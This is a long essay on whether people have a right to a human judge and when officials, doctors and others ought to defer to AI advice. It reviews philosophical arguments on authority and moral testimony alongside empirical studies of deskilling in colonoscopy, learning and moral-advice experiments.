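A judge who deals with forty defendants in a morning may not look up from the file. In a study of American asylum cases that Tasioulas discusses, officials allocated applications to judges at random, yet one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent. Some of the people who came before the first judge probably did not feel recognised as moral equals.

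Susienka can say that a careless judge fails in a duty but still has it. The applicant can also accuse the judge of not listening, while it would make little sense to accuse a program of that. But she gets no respect from either, and a fair program might at least give her asylum. A right to a human decision does not guarantee that the person deciding will give her any attention.

The legal theorist Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare machine sentencing with the courts we have, not with an ideal those courts have never met. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, which appears in the same book as Chiao's chapter, replies that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing the ideal. Both points are reasonable. If attention to the defendant is part of the ideal, courts should find out how much attention defendants get now. They could record how long judges spend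 on each case, or check whether the written reasons address the defendant's main argument. A court that did badly on both measures could not easily claim to protect defendants' dignity.

Zoe McCallum raised a further objection in November 2026, that a defendant may prefer the fairer process even if a machine carries it out. The asylum applicant might well choose the program if she knew the first judge's record. It would be odd to insist on a human judge out of respect for her as a reasoning person, and then overrule her reasoned choice. Susienka accepts this for people who have suffered biased treatment, and does not want to prevent anyone from having an AI judge. This suggests that the right to a human judge should belong to the person judged, who could give it up.

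We know little about whether people would choose a human judge or an algorithm. In a remark quoted by Tasioulas, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even knowing that a human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. In a 2021 poll that Susienka cites, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, but legislators do not sentence people, so the poll is not direct evidence about judges. A better survey would tell defendants how each kind of judge had treated people like them, and how long they would have to wait for each, before asking which they preferred.

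The wait for a judge matters because it can make the choice free in name only. If a machine could hear a case tomorrow and a judge could not hear it for two years, a man in custody would probably choose the machine, whatever he thought of it. Governments would also save money each time someone chose the machine, so they would have little reason to shorten the wait.

Delay is itself a serious wrong. Tasioulas reports backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and cites an estimate that only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. Someone who waits ten years for a judge to bear the moral weight of her case has been shown little respect. Susienka grants that AI may sometimes be better than delay, but worries that governments which rely on it will stop hiring and training people.

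One response is to use judges' time for the most serious decisions. A machine could grant bail or a benefit by itself, but only a person could refuse it. Nobody needs to face an applicant in person to give her what she asked for. Huq objects to one-sided arrangements of this kind, because reviewers will also reverse correct refusals. An undeserving applicant may then receive money that someone else needed, or a dangerous defendant may go free. These are real losses, but they are losses of accuracy, and a society could decide to accept them so that a person answers for each refusal.

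Susienka doubts that it is enough for a judge to sign a sentence chosen by a machine, since officials under pressure to be efficient will rarely override the machine. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who calls such people "moral crumple zones" because their main job is to absorb the blame. The judge's signature can therefore provide someone to blame even though no person decided the robber's case. For the sentence to be the judge's own decision, the judge would have to know the robber's circumstances, be able to explain the six years without consulting the program, and have been willing to give him a different sentence.

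### What the law protects

According to *The right to human decision* (2026), many governments already endorse some form of this right, including Canada, China, the United States and Uruguay, as well as the European Union and the African Union. Most did so in ethics guidelines, which give the person judged little protection unless she can enforce them. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany sees a new human right to a human decision-maker emerging.

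Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, enforceable since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. As adopted, the article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

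This protects the person judged, because she can invoke it herself. But it gives her less than Tasioulas wants, since in many cases a machine may decide first and a person need only step in afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that the article does not specify how good that person's review has to be. Because the article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, companies also have an incentive to add a human signature. European regulators have said that token human involvement does not count, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

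Article 22 would not help the robber, however, because the regulation does not cover the prosecution and punishment of crimes. A separate EU directive covers those, and it prohibits fully automated decisions that harm a person unless a law authorises them and provides for at least human intervention.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a COMPAS risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis. It held that due process does not allow such a score to be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. Huq reads this as requiring a human judge. The rule protects defendants in principle, but Loomis lost his appeal. A defendant who suspects that the score decided his case has to prove it, and a judge can defeat the claim by saying that she also considered other factors.

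By 2026 courts also had to consider judges who use AI without saying so. The South African judgment *FJL v TGO* dealt with judges delegating their reasoning to AI, and India's court rules of the same year also address AI in the courts. In the United States, a 2026 ruling held that immunity protects a judge accused of delegating reasoning to AI.

Judicial immunity prevents people from suing judges for damages over what they do as judges. It exists so that judges can decide without fear of the losing side, which can usually still appeal. It therefore protects the office directly and the person judged only indirectly, by helping to keep judges independent. This justification fits poorly when a litigant complains that the judge did not do the judging, because he can hardly benefit from the independence of a judge who did not consider his case.

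Rules for judges can also protect the office more than the person judged. A ban on delegating reasoning to AI helps the courts' reputation even if the only penalty is a private reprimand. It protects the litigant if he can find out that the judge broke it and get a new hearing. To find out, he would need the judge to disclose how she used AI, because a well-written opinion may show no sign of it.

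The second robber would probably lose an ordinary appeal. The appeal court would read the opinion, find that six years was a proper sentence for good legal reasons, and have nothing to correct. But courts sometimes overturn a decision without asking whether the result was right. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the village mayor who tried the case was paid extra when he convicted. It held that the defendant was entitled to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. A court could apply the same reasoning to a judge who had not considered the case, and give the robber a new hearing even if it was likely to end in the same sentence.

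## If the machine's advice is better, why not follow it?

A defendant may have a claim to a decision by a person, but that person still has to decide whether to follow a machine's advice. Suppose a judge or a doctor knows that a program is right more often than she is. When they disagree, the program is more likely to be right, and the people affected would usually be better off if she followed its recommendation, so acting on her own view can look like vanity.

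### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz returned to the question of when anyone is justified in submitting to another's will. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must help people do what they already have reason to do. The main condition, as Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception*, is that a person would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway if she tried to follow the authority's directives than if she did not. For example, a hiker in thick fog has strong reason to get off the mountain alive. If she is more likely to do so by following a guide's directions than by choosing her own route, she has a good case for obeying him.

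The guide must also base his directions on her reasons, such as her safety, and not on his wish to be home for supper. And getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. Raz thought that people partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose, so a friend who is good at predicting happy marriages would not gain authority over whom the hiker marries.

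When these conditions hold, the guide's directive replaces the hiker's weighing of the routes. The guide has already taken the slope and the weather into account, and if she overrules him whenever she has a strong hunch, she loses much of the benefit of having a guide. Raz argued that obeying him does not make her less self-reliant, because she used her own judgement to recognise that he knew better.

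Raz was writing about commands, which are supposed to create duties, whereas a diagnostic program only gives advice. Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the prospect of doing better is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A chess player who ignores a stronger program's suggestion plays worse, but she has not disobeyed the program and owes it no explanation. But she still has a reason to follow the suggestion, because she wants to win.

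### Twenty-six disagreements

Suppose a dermatologist and a program each say whether 100 moles are cancerous, and a laboratory later finds out which are. The program gets 90 right and the dermatologist 80. Their errors are independent, so she does as well on the moles that the program gets wrong as on the rest. Both are therefore right on 72 moles (80 per cent of 90), only the program is right on 18, only the dermatologist is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2.

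| | Dermatologist right | Dermatologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Program wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The dermatologist and the program disagree in 26 cases, and the program is right in 18 of them. She will be right 90 times if she always follows the program and 80 times if she always follows her own view. If she overrides the program in ten of the 26 cases, picked at random, she will be right about 86 times.

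To do better than 90, she must be able to tell, at least roughly, which 8 cases are the exceptions. Each correct override adds a right answer and each mistaken override removes one, so more than half of her overrides must be correct. If she overrode the program six times and was right four times, she would reach 92. Feeling sure is not enough, because she may have felt just as sure about many of the 18.

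Real errors are rarely independent, since some moles are hard for anyone to diagnose. If she were right in only 4 of the 10 cases the program gets wrong, but still right in 80 overall, they would disagree in 18 cases and the program would be right in 14 of those.

Suppose that after some years of following the program she is out of practice, and her accuracy falls to 65 per cent. If their errors are independent, the number of the program's mistakes she could catch falls from 8 to 6.5 in 100 cases. She now disagrees with it in 38 cases, and her chance of being right when she does has fallen from 31 to 17 per cent. The case for deferring has grown stronger, although the program is no better. The two also agree on a wrong answer in 3.5 cases instead of 2, and in those cases there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

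The argument assumes that she knows these figures. Raz held that an authority must be knowable, meaning that people can form reliable beliefs about whether it meets the conditions, though Kirby finds that other parts of his work conflict with this. Placani criticises this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The requirement is easy to meet for moles, because laboratory results show whether a diagnosis was right. A judge who consults a program about sentences has no such test, so she has less reason to defer to the program even if it is just as good.

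### Dependence by sound steps

Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, discusses cases like the dermatologist's in *The Death of Judgment?* (2026). Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) outlines his argument. He accepts that it is often rational to defer to a machine whose advice is reliably better, but he warns that repeatedly deferring over a career may erode the abilities that meaningful human control depends on.

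In his essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He described someone who relies on a book for his understanding, a pastor for his conscience and a doctor for his diet, and so need not make any effort himself. Kant thought people were to blame for this dependence when they lacked courage rather than intelligence, and he urged them to have the courage to think for themselves.

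Thomas A. Smith argues that this account does not fit the dermatologist, who was neither lazy nor timid. She followed the program each time because doing so made a correct diagnosis more likely. If she now showed the courage and maturity to trust her own eyes, her accuracy would fall from 90 to 65 per cent, and her patients would be worse off.

At each step she left out the small loss of practice, but counting it would hardly ever change what she ought to do that day. The practice she loses on a single mole is tiny, and the patient in front of her gains nothing if she stays sharp for somebody else. Hospitals face the same problem in surgery, where a trainee has to operate on some patients whom a senior surgeon would have treated better. They solve it by scheduling and supervising the practice rather than relying on the trainee's courage. This supports Thomas A. Smith's conclusion that preserving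 judgement is a problem of institutional design.

Institutions can also speed up the decline, and he singles out those that demand a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. Suppose a manager reviews only the dermatologist's six overrides and finds that she was wrong in a third of them. The program is wrong a tenth of the time, so he tells her to stop, even though her overrides had raised the clinic's accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent.

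Thomas A. Smith expects the benefits of human judgement to become harder to measure as machines improve, and the arithmetic supports him. If the program were right 99 per cent of the time, it would make 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and a dermatologist who was right 80 per cent of the time could catch at most 8 of them. A clinic would have to follow thousands of patients to find out whether she was helping, and an administrator looking for savings might not wait for the results.

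### One's own affairs and other people's

But if the machine is better, why should anyone work to preserve the human ability? Thomas A. Smith gives two reasons, which apply to different people.

A person deciding his own affairs may weigh for himself the value of taking part in the decision. A man who is thinking of leaving a secure job to open a bakery might consult a program that predicts he would be happier staying. He can follow the prediction, or accept a higher risk of regret because he wants the choice to be his. The same man may readily let an algorithm manage his pension. Raz holds that how much it matters to decide something for oneself is generally a fact, whatever the person believes about it, while Thomas A. Smith leaves the person to decide how much it matters.

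An official decides for other people and has no such freedom. A judge may not work through a hard case herself for enjoyment, or to keep her mind sharp, if the litigant would be worse off for it. The litigant's claim to a decision by an answerable office justifies human judgement here, and Thomas A. Smith insists that this claim belongs to the litigant, not the judge. His argument therefore does not rely on Susienka's further view that officials lower their own dignity when they delegate. It also follows that a judge cannot waive the litigant's claim because she is busy or the program is good.

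### Adopting or signing

On this view, a judge may use a machine's analysis, but she must adopt it and "not merely sign it". Thomas A. Smith thinks this resolves the apparent conflict between accuracy and judicial independence, because the litigant gets both the better analysis and a judge who answers for the result. To adopt an analysis, a judge would presumably have to follow its argument, check it against the file and be ready to defend it as her own.

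But the conflict returns when the judge reads the analysis carefully and is not convinced. Suppose her record and the program's are the same as in the dermatologist's case, and suppose for the moment that the legal questions have right answers. She starts out disagreeing with the program in 26 of 100 cases. If she adopts only the analyses that persuade her, her accuracy depends on which ones do. She might be persuaded in 16 of the 18 cases where the program is right and in 4 of the 8 where it is wrong, and she would then decide 92 cases correctly. If she were persuaded in only 10 of the 18, and in 4 of the 8, she would get 86 right, and having an answerable judge would mean four more errors in every 100 cases than deferring to the program. If every fluent analysis persuaded her, she would match the program's 90, but her agreement would add little more than a signature. Adoption improves on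 deference only if sound analyses persuade her sufficiently more often than unsound ones.

Judges may also remain in doubt after reading everything. Cox (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, points out that judges sometimes do not know what they ought to do, and she takes this as a reason to doubt arguments that favour human judges because they can explain their decisions. A judge who is unsure could still adopt an analysis she thinks is probably right, provided she admits her doubts. If she put her name to a confident opinion she only half believed, she would be closer to signing it than to adopting it.

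Thomas A. Smith identifies another danger. A system that prepares the record can determine which questions a judge considers, and even a conscientious judge may not notice. For example, a program might reduce a 900-page asylum file to a summary and a list of three issues. It might leave out a police report about the applicant's brother, which would have supported a fourth ground for protection. The judge could decide the three issues carefully and well, and a reviewer who checked her answers would find nothing wrong, because the mistake was that nobody considered the fourth ground.

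### Why moral deference seems worse

Few patients would mind if a dermatologist accepted a program's diagnosis of a mole, but more might mind if she accepted its advice on whether to tell a frightened man that he was dying. Philosophers were arguing about this difference long before language models existed, using examples of people who deferred to friends or priests.

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) begins with someone who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. He may trust a friend who tells him that animals can suffer, and he may assess her arguments. But it seems odd for him to accept purely on her word that eating meat is wrong. This is puzzling because, if she is reliable, he would apparently gain knowledge by trusting her, and knowledge is usually worth having.

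Hills's explanation is that he would still lack moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why it was wrong to break a particular promise can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for a conclusion she is given, and she can do both for a similar case that differs in some detail. A friend cannot give someone these abilities by announcing a verdict, because they take practice.

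Understanding helps people judge the next case correctly, and Hills thinks it is also necessary for what Kant called moral worth. Kant described a shopkeeper who is honest out of self-interest, and Hills adds one who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. This second shopkeeper may mean well, but he is not responding to what makes honesty right, so his action is right but not morally worthy.

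The philosopher Robert Howell worries more about character. His paper *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014) imagines an app that answers moral questions. A man who gives to the needy because a source he trusts told him he should may feel nothing for them, and his belief may be unconnected to the rest of what he thinks. Hills replies that feelings and connections can come later, and that a true belief is a reasonable place to start.

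She still thinks moral deference is sometimes acceptable, though usually less than ideal. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he cannot stop would be unwise to drink any. Likewise, people with poor moral judgement may do better to find somebody who can tell them what to do.

### In defence of taking moral advice

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that even this concedes too much. People take moral advice all the time, and nobody finds it strange. In one of her examples, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. They know they would benefit from one of the answers, and thinking longer might only make them more biased, so they ask a friend and accept what she says.

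Some people are also better than others at seeing when a moral idea applies. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, which takes practice on many images. Hills herself discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's invented character Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but recognises only the blatant kind. He would do well to believe the women he knows when they call a man sexist, even if he cannot see why.

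Sliwa explains the odd cases in other ways. Suppose a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. We are disturbed because he needed to ask, but someone that ignorant should take the advice. The question about meat is different because thoughtful people disagree about it, and another equally sensible friend might have given the opposite answer. The owner of a painting has the same problem if half the experts call it a Monet and half call it a fake, although that question is not a moral one.

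These explanations help show when it might be reasonable to take a machine's word. A language model has no stake in the couple's wedding, which is an advantage as long as it does not just tell them what they hope to hear. Another model might give a different answer about eating meat, and a user who trusted either would have no way to know which was right.

Of Sliwa's characters, Maria most closely resembles Thomas A. Smith's dependent professional. She has so little confidence that she leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa says that moral testimony is not to blame, because it would be just as troubling if her husband decided what she wore and ate. Each question Maria asks him might be sensible, so examining her questions one at a time would not reveal the problem, which is that she no longer makes any moral decisions herself.

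A post on a philosophy blog, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), makes a simpler reply to Hills. Even if testimony fails to provide understanding, it does not follow that people would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. A pupil who looks up the answer in the back of a textbook can still work out why it is correct, and knowing the answer may make that easier. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also rejects Hills's list of abilities as too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* (2025), Erich Matthew Jones goes furthest, defending the idea that all justified moral belief might ultimately rest on testimony.

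Whoever is right about private life, the abilities Hills lists are useful for assessing officials. A litigant is entitled to a judge who can answer for her decision, though not to a virtuous one whose every action has moral worth. To answer for the decision, she needs most of the abilities on Hills's list. If she has adopted a program's analysis, she should be able to explain it in her own words and say how the case would have come out if one important fact had been different. If she can only repeat the analysis, she can't answer for the decision.

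### Artificial moral advisers

Some philosophers want machines designed to give moral advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) survey the proposals in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. One kind of adviser would help users correct their biases. Another would ask them Socratic questions and leave them to reach their own conclusions. At the extreme, Eric Dietrich suggested in 2001 that machines should take over moral decisions altogether. The usual argument for moral advisers is that people would reach better moral decisions more reliably.

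Critics answer that people who defer to machines stop growing morally, contribute less to their community's thinking, and are not being true to themselves. Landes and colleagues add that deferring to a language model is worse than deferring to a friend, because the model produces its advice without any concern for truth. They do not think this matters if a user assesses the reasons for herself, since a good argument is still good when it comes from an unreliable source.

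This favours the Socratic adviser, but that design has a drawback. Sliwa's couple asked a friend because they did not trust their own reasoning about money. An adviser that only asked questions would leave the decision to the couple, who had just admitted they were biased.

Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, is more hopeful about advanced systems that choose their own ethical standards. He argues that even these systems could not bear responsibility, because they would lack the emotions through which people perceive what matters morally. People would therefore have to stay involved in the decisions, which would exercise their practical wisdom. But responsibility only gives people a reason to stay involved; it doesn't ensure that they do. If an official has to justify her decision only when she departs from a recommendation, responsibility may instead encourage her to defer, because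 agreeing is safer.

### Do people weigh the reasons?

So it matters whether people accept a machine's moral advice because of its reasons. Readers often rate such advice highly, but high ratings do not show whether they have weighed it. Landes and colleagues ran three online experiments in Britain to find out.

In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody promises to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, which always favoured the altruistic choice for some participants and always the selfish one for others. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to GPT-4o or to a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

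Those who received selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who received altruistic advice. Advice attributed to the philosopher and advice attributed to the model did not differ significantly in their influence, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (58 out of 100, against 51). However, the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a difference in influence of around ten points. It is therefore good evidence that both advisers influence people, but weaker evidence that they do so equally.

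In the second experiment, 490 participants each answered one of two dilemmas before and after receiving advice. Between the two answers, they tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be helpful to half of them and useless to the rest. The useless version advised one person with idle teammates to try interpretive dance and buy at least three potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, users rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38. AdviceAI then appeared to give its own view of the dilemma, but the text was a passage from the first experiment.

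The chatbot's earlier performance had no significant effect on how far people changed their answers. Based on the researchers' estimates, selfish advice shifted answers about 18 points towards selfishness, whether people had used the helpful or the useless version. Altruistic advice shifted them the other way by about 6 points after the helpful version and 11 after the useless one. Across all conditions, the average change, regardless of direction, was 18.5 points.

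This could mean that people ignored the source and responded to good reasons, as a defender of moral advisers would hope. The third experiment tested that idea on 663 people, using only selfish advice from the helpful chatbot. One group received the original reasons. Another received a bare recommendation, which the researchers padded to the same length by restating the dilemma. The last group received absurd reasons, such as that an underpriced laptop might become sentient and feel unappreciated.

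On a scale where 50 was fully altruistic, the bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness. The absurd reasons moved them about 7 points towards altruism, which the researchers had not predicted. Giving good reasons did not have a significantly larger effect than giving none, and across those two groups combined the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9. Yet people who had read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink.

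Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer. They cite a study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in which adding a justification to ChatGPT's advice on a life-or-death dilemma did not make the advice more persuasive either.

The conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. Judging by the averages, recommendations with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, and those with no reasons moved them by about 7. The gap may be due to chance, or it may be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The dilemmas were also familiar. Everybody knows why a person might want an extra $100, so listing reasons for taking it could add little, and a bare recommendation may have prompted some people to reconsider reasons they already had. The third experiment also had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people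 treat a machine's reasons differently from a friend's.

Even so, the results should worry anyone who relies on judges to adopt analyses and not just sign them. Participants rejected ridiculous reasons, but when a program that is right nine times in ten makes a mistake, its analysis will seldom be ridiculous. It will cite real cases and overlook something. Judges have legal training and a duty to the parties, so they may read more critically than volunteers answering questions about a laptop. A court could test this by giving its judges both sound analyses and equally fluent ones with a serious flaw, and counting how many of each they accept.

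## Does delegation weaken the capacity to judge?

A judge who accepts a fluent but flawed analysis might have caught the flaw ten years earlier, when she still wrote her own analyses. Thomas A. Smith's warning about repeated deference depends on people losing judgement in this way. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the dermatologist whose accuracy fell to 65 per cent is not evidence, because the example was invented.

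Those who think delegation weakens the capacity to judge argue that people acquire this capacity through practice. Delegation gives people less practice, they argue, so the capacity fades in those who had it and never forms in beginners. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, expects people to lose their skill at moral decisions in this way unless they make an effort to keep it.

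The argument could fail at two steps. Aristotle and Kant both thought that judgement needs practice, but practice may not be enough. Grove and Meehl found that experience made almost no difference to how well experts did against formulas. If a psychiatrist has learned little from twenty years of predictions that nobody checked, delegating them will hardly weaken her judgement. Delegation also does not always leave people with less to judge. An official who stops calculating benefits may spend the time hearing appeals, which require more judgement.

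### Moral skills

The best-known version of the worry that delegation weakens judgement comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In *Moral deskilling and upskilling in a new machine age* (2015), she starts with twentieth-century machinists and artisans, whose practical knowledge lost its economic value when machines took over their work. Meanwhile, engineers and office workers gained new skills. She argues that information technology could have a similarly mixed effect on moral skills, and discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots.

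In her account, practical wisdom develops from moral skills, which people need repeated practice to acquire. Suppose a manager has to refuse an employee's request for leave to care for his father. If she writes the letter herself, she has to think about what he already knows, what will hurt him and what she can offer instead. If a program writes a tactful letter for her, he may be no worse off, but she has not had to imagine his position. After a hundred such letters, she may be worse at imagining an employee's position or, if she is new to the job, may never have learned how.

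Vallor thinks that technology could also improve people's moral skills, but that market and cultural forces do not currently push it that way. Her argument is therefore a hypothesis about what will happen if nobody intervenes.

### Everyday decisions

In 2022 Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman applied the argument to ordinary decisions. They grant that algorithms may become fairer than people, and ask whether any worry would remain. Their answer relies on Aristotle's view that people become generous or just by repeatedly making the choices a generous or just person would make. Someone who is asked by phone to give money to the orphans of police officers has to decide whether the caller is honest, what she can afford this month, what she has already given and whether other causes matter more. She becomes generous by making such decisions well and often.

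Many people get most of this practice at work, particularly in middle management, where they decide whom to hire, whom to dismiss and who should get a loan. Eisikovits and Feldman expect software to take over many of these decisions. They also suggest that people who judge less at work may become worse at judging in private life.

They illustrate the loss with the case of Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family, and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer sentenced him to eleven months, less than the minimum, and let him out of jail during the day to work. He finished the sentence and found a new job, but the prosecution appealed, and a higher court ordered the minimum sentence. Forer imposed it and then resigned.

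Forer lost the opportunity to judge but not the ability. She resigned because she could still see what sentence was appropriate and the law barred her from imposing it. A judge who had worked under fixed sentences for her whole career would be a better test, especially if she then had to decide a case they did not cover.

The claim about spillover matters most, because without it people could keep their judgement by exercising it at home. Eisikovits and Feldman offer it as a possibility, without evidence. Spillover would have to apply to gains in judgement as well as losses. If years of hiring people do little for a manager's judgement as a parent, she should not become a worse parent when software does the hiring.

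### Valuing what machines do well

Delegation might also change what people want from a decision. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, the management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum argue that morality and decisions shape each other. People decide by their existing norms, but when they find a satisfactory way to settle a new kind of conflict, they keep using it and it becomes a norm. If algorithms settle more of these conflicts, they will help to form the norms.

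Moser and colleagues argue that "reckoning", a term they take from Brian Cantwell Smith, tends to displace judgement. Before a moral question can be given to an algorithm, somebody has to restate the question in terms of fixed values and measurable facts, which leaves out the work of finding out which values are at stake in the situation. They fear that people will forget that anyone restated the question. They also think it naive to expect ethical design to keep people in control, since building ethics into a system requires the same restatement.

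Two of their examples come from the home. People who wear fitness trackers begin to treat health as a set of numbers to improve rather than a matter of how they feel. Children who use voice assistants learn to give commands without saying "please" because the device responds to a commanding tone. Their parents find this rude.

Some people go further and say that we will come to value only what machines do well. This could happen even though the history of calculation seems to show the reverse, because people can lose respect for a skill while their institutions demand more of what it produces. People stopped admiring mental arithmetic once machines could do it, and nobody praises a teacher for adding up marks quickly. But a school may care more about marks than it used to because software can compare them across thousands of pupils.

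There is little evidence for the stronger claim. Fitness trackers may change what people pay attention to, but someone who has walked 10,000 steps can still notice that she feels ill. Better evidence would come from organisations that automated work towards aims that were easier to measure and then dropped another aim, such as keeping patients company.

Language models also weaken part of Moser and colleagues' argument, because a manager can describe an employee's situation to a model in ordinary words without first reducing it to fixed values.

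### What happened to the colonoscopists

The most discussed evidence that AI weakens skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the proportion of examinations in which she finds at least one. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so researchers could see how the doctors did without it.

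*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations in the three months before the AI system arrived with those in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system's arrival, while the doctors were getting used to it. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

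| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

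There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole drop. The study did not include centres that had never used AI for comparison. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and busier doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, but an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a worse three months anyway.

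The last row of the table is also odd, because doctors using AI found adenomas less often than the same group had before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors had become worse and AI made up for only half of the loss. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would also explain at least part of the drop without AI.

Even if AI was responsible, three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused when they work without them. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less thoroughly on days when no mark will appear. This would harm patients, but a warning at the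 start of the day might correct it, which would not be possible if the skill itself were lost.

A Japanese study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of the centre's examination rooms had an AI system, and the study compared 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the others. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before AI arrived improved even in the rooms without it, while those who had started below 25 per cent showed no significant change in those rooms. The study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but it was also observational, covered only one centre and was not an exact replication. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the Polish result as settled.

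Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a much larger American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, in which adenoma detection rose with AI whatever the doctor's skill. This does not resolve the disagreement, because the worry raised by the Polish study is about how doctors perform without AI.

Spotting a growth on a screen is a perceptual skill, and it is relevant to judgement because a doctor who does not see the growth cannot judge what to do about it. But none of these studies measured how well doctors decide whether to remove a doubtful growth from a frail patient of 85. The Polish and Japanese studies also could not test whether beginners fail to develop skill, because the Polish doctors all had long experience and the Japanese analysis excluded examinations by novices.

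### Learning with an assistant

Experiments on learning are more relevant to beginners. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published one with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and those with the hints did 127 per cent better. In a later exam taken without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the hints did about as well as those without AI.

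In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a similar result for 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without one. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things tended to do better than people who simply had it write the code.

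These experiments are good evidence that beginners can complete a task with AI but learn less from it. They are only indirect evidence about judgement, because they tested knowledge of mathematics and programming soon after practice, using questions with right answers. Still, a programmer who does not understand a library will find it hard to judge whether a machine has used it well.

Two other findings get a lot of attention but are weaker evidence. Zhou mentions a 2025 study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without AI. This measures effort on one task and doesn't show whether the writers became less capable. The other finding comes from Anthropic researchers, who examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. *Offloading Ourselves* (Boyd, 2026), the founding document of a council on AI ethics at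 the American Enterprise Institute, reports that they found a potential for severe harm to the user's own judgement in about one of every few thousand conversations, and mild cases in about one in sixty. The researchers classified conversations and did not measure how well users judged afterwards.

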